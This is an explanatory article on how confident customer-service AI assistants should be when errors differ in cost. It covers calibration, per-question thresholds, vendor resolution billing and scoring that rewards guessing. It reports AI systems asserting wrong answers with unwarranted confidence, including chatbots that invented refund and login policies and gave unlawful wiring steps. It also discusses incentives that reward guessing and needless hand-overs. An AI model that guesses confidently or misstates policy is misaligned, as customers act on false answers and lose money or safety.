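# How confident a customer-service AI should be when some mistakes cost more than others

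## What the assistant decides, and what calibrated confidence means

A customer-service assistant is an AI system that talks to a company's customers, usually in a chat window on its website or app. Most current assistants use a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. Companies connect the model to their help articles, policies and customer records, then let it answer thousands of questions a week.

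Some of a customer-service assistant's answers will be wrong, and some wrong answers do much more harm than others. The wrong delivery day keeps a customer at home for nothing, while wrong advice about a swollen phone battery could lead to a fire. An assistant that requires the same level of certainty before answering either question will be too cautious about deliveries, too careless about batteries, or both. How sure it should be, and how a company can vary that by question, depend partly on arithmetic and partly on how language models behave.

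### From the message to the reply

*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant in daily use. When a message arrives, the system loads the stored conversation and trims it to a fixed length. A language model then picks one of seven labels for the situation, rewrites the message as a search query and notes which account details are needed. Two look-ups run in parallel. One searches the company's list of frequently asked questions by matching both words and meaning, and sorts the results by relevance. The other fetches permitted fields from the customer's records and checks them against the company's business rules. The results go into one list, from which a language model selects the entry that fits. It also chooses one of three actions: answer, ask the customer for clarification, or hand over to a human agent. Ordinary program code limits the number of clarifying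 questions and enforces the hand-over rules, whatever the model selects.

Other systems put the same stages in a slightly different order. *ShopEase* (2026), a support framework made of several cooperating programs, runs its escalation check after the look-up and before writing the reply. Fin, a commercial assistant, also has a check at the end, which its vendor says tests the finished answer for accuracy and safety. The order matters somewhat because a check that runs before the reply is written can assess only the question and the material found, not the answer itself.

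Clarifying questions and hand-overs solve different problems. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) match an ambiguous request with a clarifying question, and a missing fact with a further look-up or a hand-over. "Can I still return it?" from a customer with two recent orders is ambiguous, and asking which order they mean settles it. A customer who asks whether the warranty covers water damage may have been perfectly clear, and questioning them further won't supply a policy that the assistant cannot find. Questions also take up the customer's time. In the Model Spec (2025), its published account of how its models should behave, OpenAI tells the assistant to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking.

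A hand-over, or escalation, means passing the conversation to a human member of staff, but companies need a stricter definition to count hand-overs. *SCOPE* (2026), which turns written policies into programs that check an agent's replies, counts a live transfer, a ticket that a human specialist will handle, a notice that a human agent will be in touch, or a direct link to a live chat with one. It does not count a phone number, an email address or a link to the general help pages. That seems right, since a customer with only a phone number has to start again. An assistant that replies "please call us" has abstained, or declined to give a substantive answer, but it has not handed over. *SCOPE* also marks a reply as wrong if it hands over unnecessarily or fails to hand over when needed.

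### Confidence and calibration

To choose between answering and handing over, the assistant needs to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. This estimate, a probability from 0 to 1, is its confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) uses the same definition. A company can get the estimate in several ways, such as asking the model or looking at past results.

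The language model is only one part of the system that produces the answer. In a sample of 309 queries, Wu and colleagues' system had the right help entry among its first 50 search results 96.76% of the time, but in first place after sorting only 56.31% of the time. Swapping the language model changed the final accuracy in that test by less than one percentage point. Much of the risk of a wrong answer therefore lay in the sorting, and a model that rates only how well its reply fits the entry it was given would miss that risk.

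Calibration is agreement between confidence and results. Write *c* for the confidence attached to an answer, and let *Y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The assistant is calibrated if

Pr(*Y* = 1 | *c* = *p*) = *p*

for every value *p* that it uses. In words: of all the answers with confidence 0.8, 80% are right. The definition is about groups of answers. Nobody can say of one answer alone whether its confidence was calibrated.

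Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers with confidence 0.9 and 100 with confidence 0.6. If it is calibrated, about 90 of the first group and about 60 of the second are right. If 75 in each group are right instead, the assistant is overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.6, by 15 points each time. Its average confidence is still 0.75 and its overall accuracy 75%, so comparing only the averages would miss both errors.

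DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, had eight language models predict human decisions, such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations, and then choose between acting on the prediction and escalating to a person. They used the escalation rates to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. For GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, this estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. Under particular conditions, however, the estimate ranged from 38 percentage points too low to 27 points too high.

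Another weakness of calibration is that an assistant can achieve it without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Lin and colleagues point out that an assistant is perfectly calibrated if it reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Confidence is useful for deciding what to hand over only if it is higher for answers that are more often right.

### Probability, tone and threshold

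"The assistant was very confident" can mean that its answer was probably right, that its reply sounded sure, or that it answered when it could have transferred the customer to a person. A company that wants to change how confident its assistant is needs to know which of these it means.

An assistant's tone is easy to mistake for the probability that it is right, because tone is all the customer sees. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence that 30 models expressed in language with their internal confidence signals, across 10 tasks. For individual answers, the two agreed only weakly. Models trained to follow instructions, the kind that companies deploy, often expressed too much confidence. Cues in the prompt about what attitude to take raised the expressed confidence without bringing it closer to the internal signals. Instructing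 an assistant to sound cheerful and certain can therefore change the tone of every reply without changing how many replies are correct.

Developers do ask for tone to follow probability. In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks that Claude avoid conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it has. OpenAI ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, a confident wrong answer. Silence thus ranks above a wrong answer even when the wrong answer comes with a hedge. The same guideline makes the wording depend on the stakes as well, and asks for more explicit doubt where an error could cost the user money or health. This is compatible with honest probabilities. Stakes can decide how prominently a reply mentions a one-in-ten chance of error, and it remains one in ten. (The ranking comes from the October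 2025 version of the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announce a revision in August 2026 with a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits.)

The threshold is the lowest confidence at which the assistant should answer instead of handing over. Language models have something like a threshold of their own. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 1,000 multiple-choice questions. When it had to answer all of them, it got 63.7% right. They then gave it the same questions with an option to abstain and a prompt that urged caution. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6%, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Its confidence in the first round predicted where it would abstain in the second. It mostly abstained when that confidence was below about 77% and mostly answered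 when it was higher, although the prompt hadn't specified a threshold.

The same researchers then altered confidence directly in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, by strengthening or weakening the internal activity that goes with high confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time at the weakest setting and 7.0% at the strongest. By their analysis, about two thirds of that effect came through the change in confidence and about a quarter through a change in the rule for using it. So confidence and threshold are separable in a model, though changing one also changes the other a little.

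A company can't predict whether a model will answer too often just from knowing that it is overconfident, because a model that overrates its accuracy can still be more reluctant to act than one that underrates it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told their models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and defined each model's threshold as the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. GPT-5-mini underrated its own accuracy in most conditions, yet its threshold was 53%, so it acted on predictions little better than a coin toss. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, estimated its own accuracy at 97%, far above the true figure, but escalated so readily that its fitted threshold was above 100%.

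Overstating confidence has the same effect on an assistant's decisions as lowering its threshold. Suppose an answer has a true probability *p* of being right, the assistant overstates that probability by a fixed amount *μ*, and its threshold for answering is *τ*. It answers when *p* + *μ* ≥ *τ*, which is the same as *p* ≥ *τ* − *μ*. With a threshold of 0.95 and an overstatement of 0.05, it makes the same decisions as a calibrated assistant with a threshold of 0.90. Both hand over the same cases, so telling them apart requires comparing their confidence with their results, not just counting hand-overs.

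Models' self-reported confidence complicates this. Kumaran had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and then decide whether to show the answer to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". The rating predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. This suggests that the rating partly reflects the model's readiness to answer, so a company that compares it with a threshold may be measuring that readiness as well as the probability that the answer is right.

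When a mistake would do more harm, the threshold for answering without a hand-over should rise, but the assistant's estimate of its chance of being right should not change. Suppose its advice on swollen batteries is right nine times in ten. That rate is the same whether an error would be harmless or start a fire. If the company told the assistant to report a confidence of 0.6 to get more hand-overs, the figure would be false, and staff who saw it beside a draft reply would distrust drafts that were mostly correct. The company also could no longer tell an estimation error from a deliberate margin. Raising the threshold instead lets people see and adjust how cautious the assistant is. If the probabilities are calibrated, a threshold that depends on the consequences of each choice is also the best possible rule in the simple case where answers are either right or wrong, as *Trusted Uncertainty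 in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out.

### One shop, five types of question

This example uses invented figures for a hypothetical electronics shop that receives 10,000 contacts a week through its assistant. The contacts fall into five query types, which are groups of questions for which a wrong answer does similar harm. The figures assume that the assistant answers everything.

| Query type | Typical question | Contacts a week | Answered correctly | Wrong answers a week |
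|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | Where is my parcel? | 6,000 | 97% | 180 |
| Return window | Can I still send this back? | 2,500 | 93% | 175 |
| Warranty cover | Will you repair this for free? | 1,200 | 85% | 180 |
| Hijacked account | Someone has changed my password. What now? | 250 | 90% | 25 |
| Swollen battery | My phone is bulging. Can I charge it? | 50 | 90% | 5 |
| All types | | 10,000 | 94.35% | 565 |

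The overall accuracy of 94.35% is higher than a real system might reach. Wu and colleagues describe an assistant that reviewers judged correct in 89.52% of sampled sessions after launch, compared with 79.00% for the system it replaced.

Order status makes up 60% of the shop's contacts, so it dominates the average. If the assistant got every battery question wrong, overall accuracy would fall only to 93.90%. If its accuracy on order status also improved from 97% to 98%, overall accuracy would be 94.50%, and a manager who watched only that number would think the week had gone well.

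The average is also a poor confidence figure. An assistant that attached 0.9435 to every answer would be calibrated over the week as a whole, but it would overstate its chances on warranty questions by more than nine points and understate them on order status by almost three. If it instead used the share correct for each type (0.97, 0.93, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.90), its confidence would match results within every type. It would then be calibrated by the definition above, even though some answers within a type would still be more likely to be right than others.

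A calibrated assistant can still behave badly if the shop gives it the same confidence threshold for every kind of question. With a threshold of 0.80, it answers every question, and 30 customers a week with a hijacked account or a swollen battery get a wrong answer. At 0.92, it hands all 300 of those conversations to staff, along with 1,200 warranty questions. At 0.95, it also hands over the questions about returns, and staff must handle 4,000 conversations a week.

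Suppose the shop wants people to handle battery questions and the assistant to handle warranty questions. No single threshold can do that, because the assistant is more confident, and more often right, about batteries (0.90) than about warranties (0.85). Any threshold high enough to stop it from answering battery questions also stops it from answering warranty questions. Better calibration would not help, since the confidence figures already match the results. The shop could get the split it wants by setting separate thresholds, such as 0.80 for warranty questions and 0.95 for battery questions. Whether those numbers are sensible depends on how bad a wrong answer of each type would be.

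## How service metrics reward a confident answer to every question

Support departments record whether an issue closed, whether staff had to step in, how long the work took and how the customer rated it. They seldom record how bad a wrong answer was. An assistant can therefore do well on all of these measures by answering every question with the same confidence, even questions about safety hazards such as swollen batteries.

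### Four common metrics

First-contact resolution is the share of customer issues that a company counts as settled in the first contact. Companies can rarely check each case, so they usually count an issue as settled if the customer does not return about it within a set time, such as seven days. If 1,000 customers write in and 80 return within the week, the rate is 92%. This method can wrongly count a customer who writes again about something unrelated as a failure. It can also count a customer who gives up on the chat and phones instead as a success, unless the company links its chat and phone records.

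The automation rate, which vendors also call containment or deflection, is the share of conversations closed without a human. It rises when the AI answers correctly, but also when the customer believes a wrong answer or gives up. It falls whenever the AI hands a conversation over to a human.

Average handling time is the total time staff spend on conversations, including writing notes afterwards, divided by the number of conversations. A lower average counts as better. Because the company divides by conversations, not issues, a wrong answer that brings the customer back can leave the average unchanged. For example, two five-minute chats about one problem give an average of five minutes, although the problem took ten minutes of staff time.

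Customer ratings usually come from a short survey at the end of the chat. A common score is the share of respondents who give a 4 or 5 out of 5. This score excludes customers who ignore the survey, and those who respond often do so before they can know whether the answer was right. For example, a customer wrongly told that a repair is free will probably be pleased when the survey appears, because the invoice hasn't arrived yet.

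All four metrics give every conversation the same weight, whether the subject was a delivery day or a battery that might catch fire.

### What vendors count as a resolution

Some vendors base their prices on automation. Fin, developed by the software company Intercom, charges for each resolution, as do Zendesk and Salesforce, which has agreed to buy Fin. All three can count a conversation as resolved when the customer leaves without replying.

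| Vendor | Price per resolution | When a silent customer counts as resolved | What prevents the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | After 24 hours of silence following an answer | A request for more help, or a later return to the same conversation |
| Zendesk | $1.50 list price | After 72 hours, if a language model judges the request settled | A follow-up from the customer, or a failed check |
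| Salesforce | $2 | When the session times out, after two hours in messaging or ten minutes by voice | Negative final feedback, or a hand-over without positive feedback |

According to Fin's help page, a customer who is frustrated with an answer and leaves counts as an "assumed resolution", and the company using Fin pays for it. The company pays nothing if the customer leaves after a clarifying question. Suppose a customer with two recent orders asks "Can I still return it?" and closes the window after the assistant replies. The vendor earns its fee if the assistant guessed which order the customer meant, but nothing if it asked. The vendor also charges the same $0.99 for a hand-over when the assistant completes a scripted procedure that the company designed to end with a member of staff. It charges nothing for a hand-over that follows from a general escalation rule or from the customer asking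 for a person.

After a conversation has been inactive for 72 hours, Zendesk uses a language model to assess whether the assistant settled the request. If the model classifies the request as settled, Zendesk bills a "verified resolution". If not, the conversation becomes a "contained resolution", which is free. This is a serious attempt to separate customers who got help from those who gave up, but the model has only the text of the chat, so a complete and plausible but wrong account of the warranty may well be billed as a verified resolution.

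The free category still improves the headline figure, because Zendesk's automated resolution rate has included contained resolutions as well as verified ones since 18 May 2026 (Zendesk, 2026). If 50 of 100 conversations pass the check and 20 fail it, the reported rate rises from 50% to 70% with no change in the assistant. The price of a verified resolution is harder to establish, because Zendesk refers customers to its sales staff for the new prices. The $1.50 figure comes from AWS Marketplace's *Zendesk Add-Ons*. Route 101's *G-Cloud 15 Zendesk Software Pricing* (2026), a reseller's price list for the British public sector, lists prices of £0.79 to £1.14, depending on volume.

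Salesforce advertises that it won't charge if a customer asks for a human or "walks away unhappy", but the actual rules are narrower. Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* reports an explanation of them by Prasad Raje, a senior product executive at the company. Salesforce charges only if the conversation has at least two turns, the customer's final feedback isn't explicitly negative, and the customer either finished without asking for a person or left positive feedback. Raje added that when a customer closes the tab, Salesforce has "no visibility into why". The company can therefore charge for a conversation that left a customer unhappy if the customer doesn't say so. By default, the charge also doesn't depend on whether the resolution was accurate, according to CXM World's *Salesforce Unveils Help Agent With Outcome-Based Pricing*.

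A resolution rate can depend heavily on how a vendor counts customers who leave without saying whether their problem was solved. In *The AI resolution rate gap*, Jovanović reports on 29,003 conversations that Outlearn, a smaller vendor, handled between October 2025 and August 2026. Its assistant closed 45.9% of them and handed over 5.7%. In the other 48.4%, the customer left, sometimes after reading a quick answer. Counting all of those as resolved would raise the rate to 94.3%. That figure is a ceiling, since some of these customers surely didn't get what they needed, and Outlearn has an interest in making its rivals' numbers look inflated. The count is still useful because few vendors give buyers enough information to make the same calculation. Jovanović also read twelve vendors' public pages in September 2026. Ten advertised a resolution rate, but only three of those explained what they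 counted.

### The shop's score under different definitions

The invented shop from the earlier example can show the effect of these choices. Suppose customers notice the error and come back within seven days after all wrong answers about order status, 60% of those about return windows, 20% of those about warranties, and 40% of those about hijacked accounts and batteries, and that nobody comes back after a right answer. These shares are also invented, but the differences between them are plausible. When a parcel fails to arrive, the customer learns within days that the delivery date was wrong, whereas a customer wrongly told that the warranty excludes a repair may pay for it and never find out.

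| Query type | Answered correctly | Wrong answers a week | Customers who return | Errors that count as resolved | First-contact resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 97% | 180 | 180 | 0 | 97.0% |
| Return window | 93% | 175 | 105 | 70 | 95.8% |
| Warranty cover | 85% | 180 | 36 | 144 | 97.0% |
| Hijacked account | 90% | 25 | 10 | 15 | 96.0% |
| Swollen battery | 90% | 5 | 2 | 3 | 96.0% |
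| All types | 94.35% | 565 | 333 | 232 | 96.7% |

Warranty and order-status questions are both at 97.0%, even though the assistant gets warranty questions wrong five times as often. A manager who relied on this column would work on return-window questions first and make no changes to warranty questions.

A second assistant hands over the last three types of question to staff, who settle every case. It answers 8,500 questions, and 285 of those customers return, so 8,215 do not. Its score depends on how the shop counts the 1,500 conversations it transferred.

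| How the shop counts | Assistant that answers everything | Assistant that hands over the last three types |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-overs count as unresolved | 96.7% | 82.2% |
| Hand-overs that staff settle count as resolved | 96.7% | 97.2% |
| Hand-overs stay out of the calculation | 96.7% | 96.6% |
| Issues correctly settled, by assistant or staff | 94.4% | 96.5% |

So the cautious assistant looks far worse, slightly better or about the same, depending on a definition that the manager may never have read. It avoids 210 wrong answers, but even under the most favourable definition its score rises by only 48 conversations, because the other 162 errors had counted as successes.

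In July 2026, Fin began moving existing customers to the third method for calculating its resolution rate. This method leaves out conversations that the assistant had no opportunity to answer, for instance because of an escalation rule. In the vendor's example, the rate rises from 33% to 50% with the same 250 resolutions. The change removes a penalty for caution from the resolution rate, but the automation rate still includes all conversations in its denominator. The dashboard also lists each escalation rule, such as one that sends swollen batteries to staff, among the things "constraining" the assistant.

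The vendor's income depends on the first row of the table. At $0.99 per resolution, the shop would pay for 9,667 resolutions a week if the assistant answered everything, including 232 wrong answers. If a general escalation rule sent the last three types to staff, the shop would pay for 8,215, and the vendor would lose about $1,440 a week. These figures assume that returning customers reopen the same conversation, which cancels the charge. If the shop instead set up the three types as scripted procedures ending in a hand-over, the vendor would charge for those too, so it would have no reason to object.

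### Why guessing wins when abstaining scores nothing

Developers create a similar incentive when they test language models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that answering "I don't know" is never the best choice under such scoring.

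The proof is short. Let *p* be the probability, as far as the model can tell, that its best answer is right. On average, answering earns

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

and abstaining earns 0. As long as some possible answer would earn the point, at least one has a chance above zero, so answering wins however small that chance is. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses a stranger's birthday as its example. A guess has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, and admitting ignorance has none.

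Kalai and colleagues compared two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to 63.2%. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and gave no answer to 2.6%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is better by 4.6 points, but it gave about twelve more wrong answers than GPT-5-mini for every extra right one. When the models answered, GPT-5-mini was right 43% of the time and o4-mini 21%.

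The difference was mostly in how often the models guessed. Once the researchers told both models that only right answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini nearly stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. OpenAI had published figures from an earlier run with the same pattern, in which a version of GPT-5-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong.

Scoring of this kind can also lead developers who look only at accuracy to drop a useful safeguard. The same researchers had four larger models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Errors fell for all four models, but so did accuracy, which went from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. When the researchers subtracted a point for each wrong answer, the same safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 5 to 28 points per 100 questions. Of the ten widely used evaluations they examined, only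 one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave very little.

First-contact resolution is more generous to wrong answers than a benchmark is. Whoever grades a benchmark has the right answers to hand, while the shop has only a record of who came back. Let *r* be the share of customers with a wrong answer who return in time. An answer then counts as a success with probability

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) = 1 − *r*(1 − *p*)

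In the invented shop, answering a warranty question has an expected score of 1 − 0.2 × 0.15, or 0.97. If a hand-over scores 0, answering always has a higher expected score, unless the answer is certain to be wrong and the customer is certain to return.

If a hand-over scores 1, the incentive reverses, and an assistant that transferred every customer would score 100%. Real staff don't settle everything. If they settle 96.5% of transfers at the first attempt, the shop would maximise its score by handing over questions about return windows, hijacked accounts and batteries, and letting the assistant keep the warranty questions, which it gets wrong most often. The formula doesn't include the harm from an error, so bad advice about a battery would score the same whether it ruined a phone or burned down a house.

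### How a metric reaches the model

A service metric affects how a model answers only if someone chooses, configures or trains the model with that metric in mind. The evidence that people do this is stronger for some of these decisions than for others.

Vendors use resolution rates to sell their assistants. Fin's *AI Resolution Rate* calls the measure "the single most important metric" for judging an assistant, and Anthropic's *Intercom provides customer service tech that delivers up to 86% resolution rates* puts the figure in its title. These pages are evidence of how vendors advertise. Buyers probably pay some attention to the rates, but we can only infer that they end up with assistants that guess more.

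Vendors also use the metric to choose between models. OpenAI describes how Intercom runs live A/B tests, in which different customers get different models, and compares resolution rates and customer satisfaction. A model that guessed more would do well in such a test if its errors surfaced late or not at all. Satisfaction scores would reflect only the errors that customers noticed before they filled in the survey. It is unclear whether these tests have ever favoured a model that guessed more.

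A company can change an assistant's behaviour by editing its instructions, without changing the model. In one experiment, GPT-4o abstained on more than half its questions when Kumaran and colleagues gave it the option and urged caution. A prompt that urged the opposite could presumably make an assistant answer more. The claim that managers write such prompts to raise the automation rate rests on their incentives, though a dashboard that lists escalation rules as constraints makes it more plausible.

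Training is potentially the most powerful way for service metrics to encourage confident answers, and the least visible. Fin trains its models on past conversations, with identifying details removed. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* describes a cycle in which data from the company's "resolution engine" helps to train each new model. The methods listed by Fin's research group include a form of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. None of this establishes that a resolution is the reward, but if it were, lucky guesses and unnoticed errors would earn it too. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* warns developers about the general problem and advises making training tasks "guess-proof".

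Training on "resolved" chats would cause problems even without a reward. Suppose the invented shop used as examples of good service every chat that the assistant closed and that led to no return within seven days. It would keep 9,667 chats a week, of which 232, or 2.4%, contained wrong answers. Among the 1,164 warranty chats, 144, or 12.4%, would be wrong. If the assistant had been handing over some types of chat and the shop counted those as unresolved, the examples would also include no hand-overs, even sensible ones.

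Explicit feedback should be more reliable than silence, but a person or a model has to interpret it. Intercom's *Was that helpful?* (2025) describes a small model that sorts customers' replies to that question. It recognised 91% of the messages that the company's existing language-model classifier had marked as negative. Intercom judges its assistant mainly by resolution rate and earns $0.99 per resolution. It says that mistaking a bad experience for a good one would abandon the customer and charge the business unfairly.

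A simpler reason ratings may favour confident replies is that a customer who can't check an answer has little to judge it by except how it sounds, and "Yes, your warranty covers that" sounds more helpful than "It probably does, but a colleague should confirm it." If developers then train on the ratings, models could learn to sound sure whether or not they are right. This is a hypothesis that needs testing. Models trained to follow instructions do often express too much confidence, but that alone doesn't show that ratings are the cause. A company could test the idea on its own chats by having reviewers mark which answers were right, then comparing the ratings of confident and hedged replies among the wrong ones.

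### What the metrics get right

In the invented shop, repeat contacts reveal 333 of 565 wrong answers (59%), including all those about order status, and nobody has to read transcripts to count them. Repeat contacts work well as a measure wherever customers discover the error quickly and get in touch again.

Charging by resolution also has advantages over the alternatives. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* includes an option at $2 per conversation, under which the vendor earns the same whether or not the customer gets help. Intercom argues that charging for resolutions aligns its interests with those of its customers, because its revenue depends on how well the assistant performs. This argument has some merit, because Fin cancels the charge when a customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period.

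A vendor can also pursue resolutions without accepting more errors. Fin reports that its Apex 2.0 model produced 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than the previous version and 16.5% fewer hallucinations, meaning confident false statements. A resolution counts as confirmed only if the customer says the answer helped, so customers who leave without replying don't raise the total. These are the vendor's own figures, and a customer can confirm an answer that later proves wrong, but the results are consistent with a model that is improving and not just guessing more.

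Needless hand-overs also do harm, which an error count alone would miss. When the invented shop hands over its last three types, staff receive 1,500 conversations a week, 1,290 of which the assistant would have answered correctly. Those customers wait for an answer they could have had at once. The 1,200 warranty questions may also join the same queue as the 50 swollen batteries, so someone with a hot phone waits behind people asking about cracked screens. The automation rate and handling time are crude measures, but they do reflect this waste.

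The shop makes nine needless transfers of battery questions for each piece of wrong advice it avoids. That may be worthwhile if it prevents a fire. If the shop also transferred questions about order status, it would make 32 needless transfers of those for each error avoided, and avoiding that error would save a customer from waiting at home on the wrong day.

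## Pricing mistakes and setting a threshold for each query type

The invented shop needs to put a price on both the mistake and the transfer to judge whether avoiding one piece of wrong battery advice is worth nine needless transfers. It can then calculate the threshold for each query type with simple arithmetic. Setting the prices is harder, and reasonable people will disagree about what to include in them.

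### What a wrong answer can cost

The error cost is the total loss, to customer and company, when the assistant gives a wrong answer and the customer relies on it. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how that loss builds up. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved families. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days, but Air Canada did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-fare flights, applied six days after the chat, and was still exchanging emails with the airline in February 2023.

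The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. That total excludes the hours that Moffatt and the airline's employees spent on the emails and the case, which ended 15 months after the chat. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare. Correcting the error before Moffatt booked would have cost almost nothing, but nobody could undo the flights afterwards.

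A mistake costs more when the company is slow to find it. Almost three months after the chat, Air Canada admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Until a company finds the error, every customer who asks the same question may get the same wrong answer.

A wrong answer can also harm a company far more than the customer who received it. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes how users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, were logged out whenever they switched devices. A support bot that signed its emails "Sam" told them this was expected under a new login policy. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the bot described a limit of one device per subscription. No such policy existed, and the company was investigating a bug. The direct harm to each user was small, but the story spread among developers,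 and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions before a co-founder apologised. The company might have lost almost nothing if the first few users had simply logged in again.

An answer can do harm even if every statement in it is accurate. The journalist Harry Booth reports that a customer of Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, asked its chatbot how to replace the plug on an extension cord, and the chatbot gave six steps. The customer lived in Queensland, where only a licensed electrician may do that work, so the chatbot should not have given the steps even if they were technically sound. A company therefore needs to count an answer as right only if the customer can also follow it lawfully and safely. Bunnings says its assistant now refers such requests to a tradesperson. Abstaining in this way, without a hand-over to shop staff, makes sense when staff shouldn't give the instructions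 either.

The Queensland Government's *Don’t do your own electrical work* lists what the customer risked: a fine of up to 40,000 Australian dollars, a danger that may appear only when a fault occurs, and an insurer's refusal to pay after a fire. Anyone else who uses the cord is also in danger.

Some mistakes become much more costly near a deadline. In the United States, a formal dispute over a credit-card bill generally has to reach the lender in writing within 60 days of the first statement that shows the error. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, a chatbot message may not count as this notice, even if the lender runs the chatbot. If an assistant wrongly says on day 5 that it has opened a dispute, the customer has almost eight weeks to discover the mistake. If it says so on day 58, the customer may lose the protection of the formal procedure.

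Nobody knows in advance which wrong answers will end badly, so the cost of an error has to be an average over its possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. The invented shop sets the cost of wrong battery advice at $8,000. That could be $500 per wrong answer for a ruined phone and staff time, plus a 1-in-100 chance of a fire that does $750,000 of damage. A manager who looked only at the previous month's cases would probably see no fire and set the cost at $500.

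### Whose loss counts

A company can easily leave its customers' losses out of the calculation. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of when to pass content-moderation decisions to people, prices a human review at the reviewer's time multiplied by an hourly rate, and an undetected error at the future business the company loses when errors drive customers away. Both figures are costs to the company, so a customer who suffers from an error but stays adds nothing to the second.

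There is a reasonable case for this approach because a company can take the numbers from its own books, and many of its customers' losses also cost the company money through complaints, refunds and lost sales. But they do so only when customers discover the error and blame the company. The method therefore underprices hidden errors, which also count as successes under first-contact resolution.

If the shop counted only its own money, it would let the assistant answer warranty questions, even though its customers would lose more than it gained. Suppose a wrong answer costs $160, of which the customer bears $130, mostly to pay an independent repairer, and the shop bears $30. Handing a question to staff costs $8, of which $7 is staff time and $1 is the customer's wait. If the assistant answers all 1,200 warranty questions in a week and gets 180 wrong, the shop saves $8,400 in staff time and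 loses $5,400 through wrong answers, a net gain of $3,000. Its customers save $1,200 in waiting and lose $23,400 through wrong answers, a net loss of $22,200.

The law sometimes shifts such losses back to the company. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website, but the Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments. Mondaq notes that a Canadian small-claims ruling does not bind American courts, but other authorities have reached similar conclusions. The trade magazine Inside Retail explains that Australian consumer law makes retailers responsible for what their chatbots tell customers about refunds. Android Authority's *Court actually holds Google responsible for everything AI Overviews get wrong* (2026) reports that a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search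 summaries and gave little weight to users' ability to check the links.

Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case* describes a more lenient ruling by a Chinese court. An AI app gave a user the wrong address for a university campus and promised 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The court dismissed the user's claim in January 2026, holding that an AI's promise does not bind the provider and that the provider had a duty to take reasonable measures, not to guarantee accuracy. The case is less relevant to a shop whose AI misstates the shop's own warranty, because this was a general-purpose app giving information about another organization's campus.

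Liability is therefore a poor measure of the full cost of an error. A customer's $130 loss is the same in every country, whatever the courts there would award. If a company priced only what a court might order it to pay, it would be least careful where courts were lenient and where losses were too small to sue over. PYMNTS reports that Lloyd's of London launched insurance in May 2025 for claims against businesses whose AI products perform badly. The premium could help a company price its legal risk, but it would not reflect losses that nobody claims for. A disclaimer may reduce the company's liability, but it protects the customer only if the customer reads it and checks the answer.

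A total of the company's and the customer's losses should include the $650.88 only once, because it was Moffatt's loss until the tribunal made Air Canada pay it. A company also should not subtract what it gained from the mistake, because a wrong answer that lets an airline keep a higher fare still harms the customer.

### Ranking mistakes that are hard to price

Few people at the shop could say whether a wrong answer about a hijacked account costs $400 or $1,600, but most could say whether it is worse than a wrong answer about the return window. Best-Worst Scaling builds a numerical scale from comparisons like this. Reviewers see a small set of cases, often four, and pick the one where an error would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. With four cases, those two choices give the order of every pair except the middle two, which is five of the six pairs.

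Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, used the method to price errors on 15,000 test questions, with language models as the judges. Each judge had to imagine an ordinary adult relying on a definite but wrong answer. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise comparisons into scores. It gives each case *i* a score *η*ᵢ, such that the odds of judges calling case *i* worse than case *j* are

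exp(*η*ᵢ − *η*ⱼ)

If four out of five reviewers thought a wrong account answer was worse than a wrong warranty answer, the odds would be 4 to 1, and from that pair alone the model would score the account error as four times as severe. With many overlapping sets, it finds the scores that best fit all the choices.

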